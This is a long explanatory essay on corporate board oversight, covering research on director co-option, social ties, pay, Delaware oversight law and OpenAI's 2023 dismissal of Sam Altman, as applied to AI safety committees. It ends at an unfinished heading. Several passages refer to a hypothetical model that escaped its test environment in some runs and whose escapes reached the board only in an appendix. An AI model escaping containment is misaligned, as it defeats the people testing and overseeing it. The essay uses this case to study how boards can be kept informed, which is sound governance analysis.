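Directors may feel some loyalty to the person who was in charge when they were chosen, even if they pass every legal test of independence. Co-option is the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office, from 0 for none to 1 for all. It averaged 0.47 in a sample of large, medium and small American companies in the S&P 1500 from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were conventionally independent, and that share stayed about the same however long the chief executive had been in office. Co-option rose steadily with the chief executive's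 tenure, as new independent directors replaced old ones. A board could therefore look equally independent every year while more and more of its members had joined under the current chief executive.

The study then compared each company with itself in different years, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between companies. A rise in co-option of one standard deviation (0.32, or roughly three more co-opted directors on a board of ten) weakened the link between poor share-price returns and the chief executive's dismissal by almost two-thirds. It also went with pay about 7% higher, or $345,380 a year, and with 3% more investment in physical assets such as plant and equipment. The higher pay didn't compensate the chief executive for more risk, since pay depended on performance no more than before and perhaps slightly less. The proportion of independent directors explained very little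 of this once co-option was taken into account.

Researchers divided independent directors into those who joined the board before the current chief executive took office and those who joined after. The later group behaved much like insiders. Boards with more independent directors from the earlier group were quicker to dismiss the chief executive after poor returns, and they paid the chief executive less. The researchers interpret this as evidence that many independent directors are not effective monitors.

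The result on dismissals has limitations. Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so the study counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced. That includes some people who left happily and misses older ones whose boards pushed them out. Forced departures are also rare, at about 2.5% of company-years, and the main test had to leave out every company that never had one, though a second test that included them gave similar results. The finding about investment disappeared when the study compared companies within an industry rather than each company with itself over time.

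Co-option grows with a chief executive's time in office, so it might simply reflect the executive's experience or prestige. Most of the results held when the part of co-option that time in office could explain was removed. Further tests ruled out the possibility that co-opted directors were lenient because they were new to the board.

### What happened when the exchanges changed the rules?

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from the same listing rules, which the exchanges proposed in 2002 and which took effect from 2003. The rules required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that did not already have one generally complied by adding new directors, all of whom were co-opted by definition. Co-option at these companies therefore rose because of the rules, not because the chief executive had become more powerful.

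Coles and colleagues used these companies to estimate the effect of co-option. To remove the effect of other reforms, they subtracted the changes over the same period at companies that had complied all along. The result for pay was larger than in the main analysis and statistically strong. The result for dismissals was in the same direction but only weakly significant, and the results for investment and for the link between pay and performance were not significant. The method assumes that the other reforms affected both groups equally, which is debatable, because companies that had avoided independent directors until 2002 may have had other problems that the reforms exposed.

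Guo and Masulis (2019; first published in a journal in 2015) studied the same rules and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Companies that had to make their board or nominating committee more independent became more likely to dismiss the chief executive after poor performance, relative to companies that already complied. Making the nominating committee independent had this effect even where most of the board was already independent, and the effect was stronger where the chief executive had previously sat on the committee.

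The two findings are compatible. Guo and Masulis examined whether a company forced to add independent directors became stricter with its chief executive, and Coles and colleagues examined whether, among such companies, those whose boards were more co-opted were more lenient. A new independent director may well be a better check than the company's own vice-president, whose career depends on the chief executive, but a worse one than an independent director who joined before the chief executive did. The companies in both studies were responding to a legal requirement, so the case for independent nominating committees is better supported than most advice about boards.

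### Co-option at OpenAI and Anthropic

The formula requires only the dates when directors joined. In June 2026, OpenAI listed eight directors of the OpenAI Foundation and described all of them except Altman as independent. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined them in July. Paul Christiano joined in September, bringing the total to eleven if nobody had left.

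Altman became chief executive in 2019, lost the job in November 2023 and got it back five days later. Either 2019 or 2023 is a reasonable start date for his tenure, since the board that took him back was largely new.

| Director | Joined the board | Since Altman became chief executive in 2019? | Since his return in November 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | No | No |
| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Yes | No (joined as part of the deal for Altman's return) |
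| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Sam Altman | 2015, and again in March 2024 | Own seat | Own seat |
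| **Co-option** | | **9/11 ≈ 0.82** | **8/11 ≈ 0.73** |

Altman's own seat counts towards the size of the board but not as a co-opted one, although it would by date alone, since he took it in March 2024. Both figures are well above the S&P 1500 average of 0.47. The share of the board made up of independent directors who joined before the chief executive took office is correspondingly low. It is 1 in 11 if Altman's tenure is dated from 2019, in which case only D'Angelo qualifies, and 2 in 11 if it is dated from 2023, compared with an average of about a third in the study. D'Angelo is the only director left from the board of November 2023 (Inside Philanthropy, 2026).

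That earlier board had six members, including Altman, and only one of them, Helen Toner, had joined since 2019. Its co-option was therefore 1/6, or 0.17. The board dismissed Altman, which fits the pattern in the research, although a single case is weak evidence.

A director's joining date doesn't show who chose them. Altman's say in most of these appointments is not publicly known, and he was not on the board when it recruited Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman. The formula also counts critics and friends alike, so Christiano adds as much to co-option as Vélez and Vince do, even though the OpenAI Foundation described him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate." The high score is a reason to find out how each director was selected.

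The formula is almost useless at Anthropic. Dario Amodei has been chief executive since the company began, so there was no earlier board, and every director except the founders counts as co-opted, including Vas Narasimhan, whom the trust appointed. If the trustees replaced every director they elect with somebody Amodei had never met, co-option would stay the same. The same problem arises at Meta, which Zuckerberg has run from the start. Companies like these also contribute very little to the findings about dismissals, because the main test compares a company's own record before and after changes in its board and leaves out any company that never forced out its chief executive.

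### Friends and acquaintances

Directors may also be lenient because they have a lot in common with the chief executive. In *It Pays to Have Friends*, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim (2009) studied the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, from 1996 to 2005. They counted a director as socially dependent if the director and the chief executive shared at least two things, such as a university, military service, a home region, an academic subject or a mutual acquaintance. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were independent once social ties counted too. These boards paid their chief executives less, tied pay more closely to performance, and were more likely to dismiss them after poor results.

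The measure is crude, because two people who grew up in the same region and both studied economics may never have met, and close friends may share nothing on the list. The sample of a hundred very large companies is also narrow, and the comparison shows only a correlation.

Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, came closer to identifying a cause. They looked for ties between directors and chief executives at S&P 1500 companies, formed through other jobs, education and organisations such as clubs and charities. Powerful chief executives were more likely to get connected directors, as Hermalin and Weisbach's model would predict. To test whether these connections did harm, they studied directors' deaths and retirements, whose timing usually has little to do with the company's performance. Deaths are the better evidence, because directors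 can choose when to retire. Connections between directors and the chief executive lowered the company's value, especially where shareholders had few other means of discipline. Connected boards also approved more acquisitions that destroyed value.

Directors who stand up to a chief executive may be snubbed by other directors. For *Keeping Directors in Line* (2003), James Westphal and Poonam Khanna surveyed directors and chief executives of large American companies. Directors who had taken part in changes that reduced a chief executive's power reported that fellow directors on other boards became colder towards them, for instance by not inviting them to informal meetings or not asking for their opinion. Those who had this experience were less likely to support similar changes later. The evidence relies on people's own reports of slights, which they may misremember. Still, it suggests that hoping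 to be welcome among directors on other boards can make a director less independent of a chief executive. Neither the exchanges' rules nor the co-option formula would detect this.

### Does high pay show that a board is captured?

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried made the best-known case that boards often side with the chief executive in *Pay without Performance* (2004). They argued that a board seat brings money, prestige and contacts, so a director who wants to keep it has little reason to annoy the chief executive over pay. Generous pay comes out of shareholders' money, and a director who owns few shares loses little by approving it. In their view, pay is restrained mainly by fear of outrage among investors and the press, which gives companies a reason to pay in forms that are hard to notice, such as generous pensions and large gifts on departure.

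The book argues from other people's studies and has no sample of its own. In one of the stronger studies, *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that oil companies paid their chief executives more when the world oil price rose, although no chief executive had caused the rise. Such pay for luck was more common at badly governed companies.

Other economists replied that pay is high because companies compete for talent, so a board that agrees to high pay may be bargaining sensibly. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, pointed out that the pay of chief executives and the market value of large American companies both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. In their model, a slightly better manager is worth a lot to a very large company. They estimated that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive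 with the most talented one would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, but that is $16 million at a company worth $100 billion.

In *Executive Compensation* (2010), Carola Frydman and Raven Saks then extended the figures back to the 1930s and found that companies grew a great deal between the 1940s and the 1970s while pay hardly moved. Company size alone therefore can't explain pay in every period. Chief executives' capture of their boards can't either, unless boards were much stricter in the 1950s even though they had fewer independent directors then.

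In the co-option study, a board made up entirely of co-opted directors was associated with chief executive pay about 22% higher than a board with none, at companies of the same size and performance. That is a meaningful sum for a favour from the board, but very small next to a sixfold increase. High pay alone is therefore a poor sign of capture. A better sign is that the board never compared the award with anything or tried to reduce it, as McCormick found at Tesla.

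### Do independent boards produce better companies?

If capture did serious damage, companies with more independent boards should perform better, but two papers report no such link. In *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black (2002) compared the composition of boards at 934 large American companies in 1991 with several measures of performance between 1985 and 1995, including profits and share returns. Companies that did badly tended to add independent directors, but there was no sign that this helped. In *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, a survey of the field, Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) also concluded that board composition was unrelated to performance, though it was related to particular decisions, such as replacing the chief executive, making acquisitions and setting pay.

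These results may mean that independent directors don't matter much, or that they help but the benefit is hard to detect because struggling companies are the ones that appoint them. Comparing people who take medicine with people who don't might similarly suggest that medicine is useless. Bhagat and Black tried to correct for this statistically, but they had no outside event like the 2003 rules to work with. Their study also counted all independent directors together. If Coles and colleagues are right that co-opted directors monitor weakly, the average would understate what the other independent directors achieve.

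In 1992, Britain's Cadbury Report recommended that listed companies have at least three outside directors. Dahya and McConnell (2005) studied chief executive appointments at British companies from 1989 to 1999, before and after the report. Boards that added outside directors became more likely to choose a chief executive from outside the company. The law did not require companies to comply, so those that changed may have differed in other ways from those that didn't, but the result is consistent with Guo and Masulis's conclusion that a board's composition affects its decisions about chief executives.

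Stricter monitoring also has drawbacks. *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Olubunmi Faleye, Rani Hoitash and Udi Hoitash, 2011) studied S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2006 and called monitoring intense when most of the independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees (audit, pay and nominations). Those boards were stricter about dismissals and excess pay, and their companies manipulated earnings less. But the companies also made worse acquisitions and innovated less, and on balance their value was lower, particularly where the business was complex. These results are again correlations. The paper suggests that busy monitors have less time to give advice and that closely watched executives become short-sighted. The point about workload may be the most relevant to AI developers, since a safety committee usually draws on the same few directors who serve on the other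 committees.

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira suggested in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that a chief executive who expects harsh treatment from the board may tell it less.

Some researchers think co-option has benefits. A chief executive who doesn't fear dismissal can take on projects that may fail, and *The bright side of co‐opted boards* reports that companies with more co-opted boards innovate more, mainly because of the co-opted independent directors. Coles and colleagues also mention preliminary results, without publishing the details, that more co-option went with a higher market value relative to assets at companies with heavy research spending and unusual risks. But Miah (2025) and his co-authors found that co-opted boards protect managers with takeover defences and arrange higher pay, and that poor financial performance follows. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* reviews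 a literature that is similarly divided.

AI developers resemble the companies where co-option looks most beneficial, because they spend heavily on research with uncertain results. But these studies measure only shareholders' gains and losses, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

### Does this research apply to safety?

Almost all of these studies measure results from the shareholders' point of view. The dismissals that Coles and colleagues counted as good monitoring followed poor stock returns. A board could be vigilant by that standard and still be dangerous. For example, it might fire a chief executive because the share price fell when he delayed a risky model. The short-sightedness that Faleye and colleagues described could also lead executives to hurry a release. The numbers in these studies therefore can't be used to predict how a safety committee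 will behave.

The causes of capture are easier to apply to safety oversight. A director who is grateful for a seat or worried about losing friends would find it awkward to accuse the chief executive of carelessness, for the same reasons it is awkward to refuse him a bonus. It might be even more awkward, because safety disputes often lack a measure, such as a share price, that could settle who was right.

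Gordon (2008) gives another reason not to judge independent directors by profits alone. He argues that they also help make disclosure more accurate and improve compliance with the law, which benefits people outside the company. If so, a study of each company's own returns would miss part of the directors' value, and Bhagat and Black's result would be less discouraging for a safety committee than for an investor.

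Research on fraud is more relevant to safety than research on pay or acquisitions, because a fraud, like a concealed hazard, is something that executives know about and directors may not. In *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, Vikramaditya Khanna, E. Han Kim and Yao Lu (2015) measured how many of a company's top executives and directors were appointed during the current chief executive's tenure. Companies where this proportion was high were more likely to commit fraud, took longer to be found out, and were less likely to dismiss the chief executive afterwards. Ties through universities, earlier jobs and social organisations had no significant effect, although they did matter in the studies of pay and acquisitions. This suggests that boards concerned about concealment should look more closely at appointments than at friendships. However, researchers can only study frauds that were discovered,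 and nobody has compiled a comparable record of safety problems that AI developers kept from their boards.

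## Why do directors often lack the information they need?

A director who is independent of the chief executive can still be unable to judge him, because the chief executive's staff write the briefing papers, draft the agenda and answer the questions. In the invented case of the model that escaped in three of 200 test runs, the safety committee could learn of the escapes only from an appendix. A stricter committee would not necessarily have learned more, because the chief executive's staff might have left out the appendix if he had expected the committee to block the release.

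### Why a strict board may hear less

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, built a mathematical model of this problem. In their model, the board advises the chief executive, who welcomes the help, and monitors him, replacing his choice of project with its own when it disagrees. It does both jobs better when it knows more about the company. If the chief executive shares what he knows, he gets better advice but runs a greater risk that the board will overrule him.

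Suppose a project is worth 10 to the chief executive if he keeps his information to himself, and 13 if he tells the board everything and gets its advice. If the board overrules him, he gets nothing.

| What he does | Chance that the board overrules him | Expected value to him |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet | 10% | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Tells a strict board everything | 40% | 0.6 × 13 = 7.8 |
| Tells a friendly board everything | 20% | 0.8 × 13 = 10.4 |

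With these numbers, he benefits from candour only if it carries a risk below about 31%, so he will be open with the friendly board and keep quiet with the strict one. The strict board overrules him less often than the friendly board, 10% of the time compared with 20%, because it never finds out what there is to object to.

The example gives a silent chief executive the same 10% risk with either board. In the working-paper version of the model, by Adams and Ferreira (2005), a more independent board is also quicker to overrule a chief executive who has told it nothing. Candour still adds to his risk, and it adds more when the board is more independent. On a scale of independence from 0 to 1, he stops sharing information above this limit:

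Limit = (U − R) / (R × (b − R))

U is the chief executive's uncertainty about the best project without the board's advice, R is the uncertainty that remains with it, and b is the value he puts on staying in control. He tolerates a stricter board when its advice is more useful, but only a more lenient one when he cares more about control. If b is no larger than R, he always shares information with the board.

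The model assumes that directors have time to investigate only one set of options, so without the chief executive's information they don't know where to look. It also assumes that he dislikes interference for its own sake, partly because it weakens his authority over his staff, and that nobody punishes him for hiding things. The last assumption is the easiest to doubt, since a board that catches its chief executive hiding something may dismiss him. OpenAI's board cited a lack of candour when it dismissed its chief executive in 2023. Adams and Ferreira answer that directors may not know what information they need, which makes it hard to punish anyone for withholding it.

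Mandatory reporting makes silence riskier for the chief executive. Suppose the safety team must send the board its test results whatever he prefers, and a strict board that has seen them would overrule him 40% of the time even if he said nothing. Silence is then worth only 6 to him, while being candid and getting the board's advice is worth 7.8. The rule can work imperfectly, because candour is his better choice even with the strict board once silence carries more than a 22% chance of being overruled.

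Adams and Ferreira expected a similar effect from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed after the Enron scandal. The act makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts. Adams and Ferreira predicted that such rules would make friendly boards less useful, and warned that making boards more independent would not improve governance unless directors got better access to information.

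Companies can also give advising and supervising to separate boards, much as some European countries have one board that manages the company and another that supervises it. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive tells the advising board everything. If he cares enough about control, he tells the supervisory board nothing, although that board sometimes learns the facts on its own. Shareholders still prefer this arrangement to a single friendly board when he values control highly. Adams and Ferreira compare the supervisory board to an audit committee, and a safety committee with the power to halt a release is in a similar position. It offers the chief executive little that he wants, so it can't rely on him to be candid and needs someone who is obliged to report to it.

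### How much do directors know?

Board meetings are private, so direct evidence is rare. For *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) obtained the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes covered one year at each company between 2007 and 2009, and recorded 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings over 4,758 pages (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011, working paper). Schwartz-Ziv read all of them and classified every item.

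The directors saw only one option for 99% of the issues they discussed, and they disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time. They asked for further information or an update on 8% of issues. About three-fifths of the items at board meetings were updates that required no decision. The chief executive attended almost every meeting of the board and its committees, so directors had few formal opportunities to discuss him without him present.

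Some of the individual stories resemble the model. One chief executive had to find a new strategic partner for his company, chose one himself and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. At another company, the figures on daily operations became so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. The directors took many months to agree that he was the wrong person for the job. Some of them told him so, he found a job elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

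In 63% of meetings, the directors on these boards asked for more information, took an initiative or declined to follow the chief executive on at least one issue. But they overruled him much less often than the boards in Adams and Ferreira's model do. The minutes don't show why. The directors may have agreed with him, he may have dropped unpopular proposals before the meeting, or he may have withheld facts that would have made them object.

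The minutes also leave out whatever the directors and the chief executive said to each other between meetings. Government ministers appointed these directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, so the results may not apply to well-paid directors at American companies. But Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach point out that earlier researchers who interviewed directors of large listed companies heard about similar habits.

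Directors' share trades suggest that they know more than this implies. In *What Do Independent Directors Know?*, Ravina and Sapienza (2010) compared independent directors with executives who traded shares in the same company. When independent directors bought, they earned substantial abnormal returns, meaning gains beyond those expected from the market as a whole. Over most periods, the executives did only slightly better. An earlier version of the paper (Ravina and Sapienza, 2006) adds that independent directors also beat the market when they sold shares shortly before bad news, or around the time the company corrected its published accounts.

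Audit committee members earned more from trading than other independent directors at the same company. This fits the idea that directors learn most where rules oblige the company to inform them. The gap between directors and executives was wider at badly governed companies, where shareholders most need well-informed directors. But trading profits only reflect knowledge that affects the share price, so a director could trade profitably on next quarter's revenue without knowing anything about a safety test.

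Outside directors also seem to do more good at companies that are easy to understand. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, studied companies that had to add outside directors under the reforms that followed Enron. Performance improved where information about the company was easy to obtain and worsened where it was hard to obtain.

The method and figures given here come from a draft by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), and the published figures may differ. The sample covered 2,897 American companies from 1996 to 2005. The researchers estimated how hard a company was to understand from how many stock analysts followed it, how much the analysts disagreed and how wrong their forecasts were. In 2000, 36% of the companies did not yet have the fully independent audit committee that the law later required. By 2005, these companies had raised their share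 of outside directors by about 11 percentage points more than the others.

An increase of ten percentage points in the share of independent directors raised the return on assets, a measure of profitability, by 2.9 points at the companies that were easiest to understand and lowered it by 3.9 points at those that were hardest to understand. Across all companies there was no clear effect, which may be why Bhagat and Black found no link between independence and performance. The estimates look suspiciously large, though. Ten percentage points is one director on a board of ten, and the draft associates that change with a 31% fall in market value relative to assets at the companies that were hardest to understand.

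*The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) suggests that lawmakers may need to adjust their expectations of independent directors according to how transparent a company is. AI developers are probably among the less transparent companies, at least on safety. Analysts' forecasts would be a poor measure of that transparency, because dozens of analysts might follow a listed developer and predict its revenue almost exactly without knowing whether a model had escaped from its test environment.

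### The duty of oversight

Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to make sure that the company has a system for bringing important information to them, rather than simply wait for executives to provide it. This duty of oversight comes from *In re Caremark International* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. William Allen, then the head of the Court of Chancery, set out the duty while deciding whether to approve a settlement between the shareholders and the directors. He saw little sign that Caremark's directors had breached it, and he described claims that directors failed in this duty as possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

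In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and said that directors breach the duty if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Shareholders must show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. A poor reporting system or a decision that turned out badly isn't enough. A Delaware company can protect its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith.

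For more than twenty years before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the case about Blue Bell Creameries, courts dismissed nearly all of these claims at an early stage. Three people died in the listeria outbreak, and the company had to recall all its products and close its plants. Tests had repeatedly found listeria in its plants in 2013 and 2014, and executives had received the results. But the minutes recorded no board discussion of listeria until after the company had begun a recall in 2015. The directors had heard some good news about sanitation, including that an outside audit had gone well.

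The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, that government inspectors visited its plants and that executives regularly told the board about operations. Leo Strine, by then Delaware's chief justice, wrote for the court that none of this was a system for informing the board about food safety. The board had no committee for the subject, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring executives to report on it. Strine called food safety "mission critical" because Blue Bell made only ice cream and could not survive without it being safe. The court concluded that the shareholders had alleged enough to suggest bad faith and let the claim proceed.

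*In re Boeing* (2021) followed two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, which killed 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software known as MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. Boeing's staff reviewed safety problems internally but had no regular channel to the board. When executives reported to the directors, they focused on production schedules and costs.

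After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the directors that the aircraft was safe and pointed to possible mistakes by the airline's crew and maintenance staff. The board held its first call about the crash almost four weeks later, and attendance was optional. The directors did not open their own investigation before the second crash.

Morgan Zurn, a judge of the Court of Chancery, let the claim against the directors proceed on both grounds from *Stone*. The plaintiffs alleged that the board had no system for learning about safety before the first crash, and that it then ignored the warning the crash gave. The second ground is more relevant to AI developers that already have safety committees. A board with a good reporting system can still breach its duty if it hears about a serious incident and accepts the chief executive's explanation without checking it.

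Both rulings came before trial, when judges must assume that the shareholders' allegations are true. Blue Bell's case later settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

The shareholders in both cases had used their right to inspect company records before suing. Boeing gave its shareholders more than 44,000 documents, so Zurn could infer that any safety report to the board missing from them probably did not exist. SB 21 may hinder such cases less than cases about directors' friendships, because shareholders can still obtain minutes and board papers.

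### How little the law requires

The SolarWinds case shows how far a board can fall short without breaching the duty. In 2020, hackers used the company's software to get into the networks of its customers, including American government agencies. SolarWinds had assigned cybersecurity to two board committees. According to the shareholders, neither reported to the full board on it for more than two years before the attack became public.

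In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Sam Glasscock, another judge of the Court of Chancery, agreed that cybersecurity was mission critical for SolarWinds, a software company, but dismissed the case. The committees existed and one of them had received a briefing, so he saw poor oversight rather than bad faith. The shareholders' claim was also weaker because SolarWinds itself had not broken the law, whereas earlier successful claims had involved companies that violated regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023. If an AI model caused serious harm without its developer breaking any law, the developer's directors could make the same defence.

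In a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that a company's officers, like its directors, owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warnings in their area upward. This duty resembles the mandatory reporting in the friendly-boards example, but courts can enforce it only after somebody discovers what the officer withheld. Damages in these suits go to the company rather than to the people its product injured.

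### What Boeing's safety committee changed

In August 2019, Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, chaired by Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral. Boeing then set up a product safety organisation that reported both to senior executives and to the committee. These changes corrected the most obvious failures alleged in the shareholders' complaint by giving some directors responsibility for safety, time to discuss it and regular information about it. The 2021 settlement also required Boeing to add a director with relevant expertise and an ombudsperson to whom certain employees could take concerns.

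Even full access to a company's records won't tell a board committee about something that nobody recorded. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door came off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to allow a repair, and nobody had made the required record of its removal.

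An expert panel appointed by the Federal Aviation Administration published its review of Boeing's safety culture the following month. The panel, which had begun its work before the door accident, described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees, some of whom doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had done more to improve how safety staff reported to directors than how factory workers reported to safety staff. One accident does not prove that the committee was useless, and nobody knows what it may have prevented.

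An AI developer could have the same problem. A safety committee might meet the head of safety every month and still not hear about a failed test because an engineer never logged it or the engineer's manager thought it was too minor to pass on.

### The right to inspect records

Under Delaware law, directors who suspect that executives are withholding information can examine the company's books and records themselves. Every director has this right for a purpose reasonably related to his or her position as a director. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery to order access, and the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, gives directors a similar right.

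The right also extends to some legal advice. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery held that a company generally can't cite lawyer-client confidentiality to withhold legal advice from its own director, because lawyers who advise the board are advising every member. But the board can form a special committee that takes its own confidential advice, and a director whose interests have openly become opposed to the company's can lose access to advice about the dispute. A director who is trying to remove the chief executive could therefore lose access to some of the company's legal advice when it would be most useful.

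Directors have practical reasons not to use the right. Suing one's own company is openly hostile, and even a fast case can take longer than the few days between a briefing and a vote on a release. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts, so a director who accepts the briefing usually runs little legal risk.

A director who does ask may receive thousands of pages of test logs and need an expert to interpret them. The right covers only records, so the director cannot use it to question engineers privately or run a new test. The director also has to know roughly what to ask for. In the invented case, a director could have demanded the full results of all 200 runs, but the forty-page briefing gave her little reason to do so unless she had read the appendix.

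Only directors have this right to inspect records, and only at the company on whose board they sit. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on its board, so any similar access depends on the trust's agreements with the company or on the narrower rights of shareholders. At OpenAI, an SSC member who sits only on the Foundation's board cannot assume that the right covers every record held by OpenAI Group.

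## What did OpenAI's board know when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. They had the legal power to remove him, and two of his most senior colleagues had given them evidence against him. More is known about this than about most boardroom disputes because several of the people involved later testified about it under oath.

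### The board and its powers

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole organisation, including the for-profit subsidiary that took investors' money. Three of its six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Investors could not vote on who sat on the board, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat. The board had no safety committee.

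Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman. They would have been a minority at the start of 2023, when the board had nine members, but Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left between March and July. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam."

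In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive tells a strict board less. Sutskever's testimony suggests that a friendly board can also learn less, because employees see no point in raising complaints about the chief executive.

### From the first complaints to the vote

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, put her complaints to Altman in writing on 30 September 2022. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes her as telling him that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos. She also asked him to bring concerns about her work directly to her, so she wouldn't have to hear them from others. Murati later said her concerns were entirely about management.

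The complaints reached the outside directors in 2023. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever confided in her. She said there was no single cause and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She had earlier said that two executives told the board about "psychological abuse" and gave it evidence, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*.

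After talking to Sutskever, the three outside directors wanted documents. He recalled that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it to the three directors as a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". He also sent the board a memo about Brockman.

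Sutskever testified in person in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His deposition gives a different impression. In it, he said that he had considered Altman's removal for a year and wrote the memo because the directors asked for it.

The memo had a serious weakness in its sourcing. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not spoken to the other people named in the memo because it "didn't occur" to him. For instance, the memo stated that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, publicly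 denied in 2024 that it had fired Altman, and wrote that it had asked him to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI.

In his memo, Sutskever suggested people the directors might want to interview. He didn't know whether anyone had followed up, and he couldn't remember discussing it with the other directors. In his deposition, he called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation."

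On 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the changes the next day and removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company in protest.

### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner's best-known complaint is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board beforehand. She said in a podcast interview that the directors learned about it on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated the claim under oath in 2026, adding, according to the Daily Journal, that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things."

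Zilis, who was on the board at the time, supported her. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports Zilis's testimony that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis isn't a neutral witness, because she works for Elon Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with Musk, who was suing OpenAI.

Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after Altman's return, and Larry Summers, another new director, replied for OpenAI in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They were arguing that the launch did not seem important enough to report, which does not contradict Toner's claim that nobody told the board.

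Both sides may be right. Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular, and boards do not normally approve every product. But the directors were supposed to oversee the public release of AI, and if they complained as strongly as Zilis says, Altman knew they wanted to hear about such decisions. The directors also knew about this failure for almost a year before they dismissed him, so it cannot explain the timing.

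### The OpenAI Startup Fund

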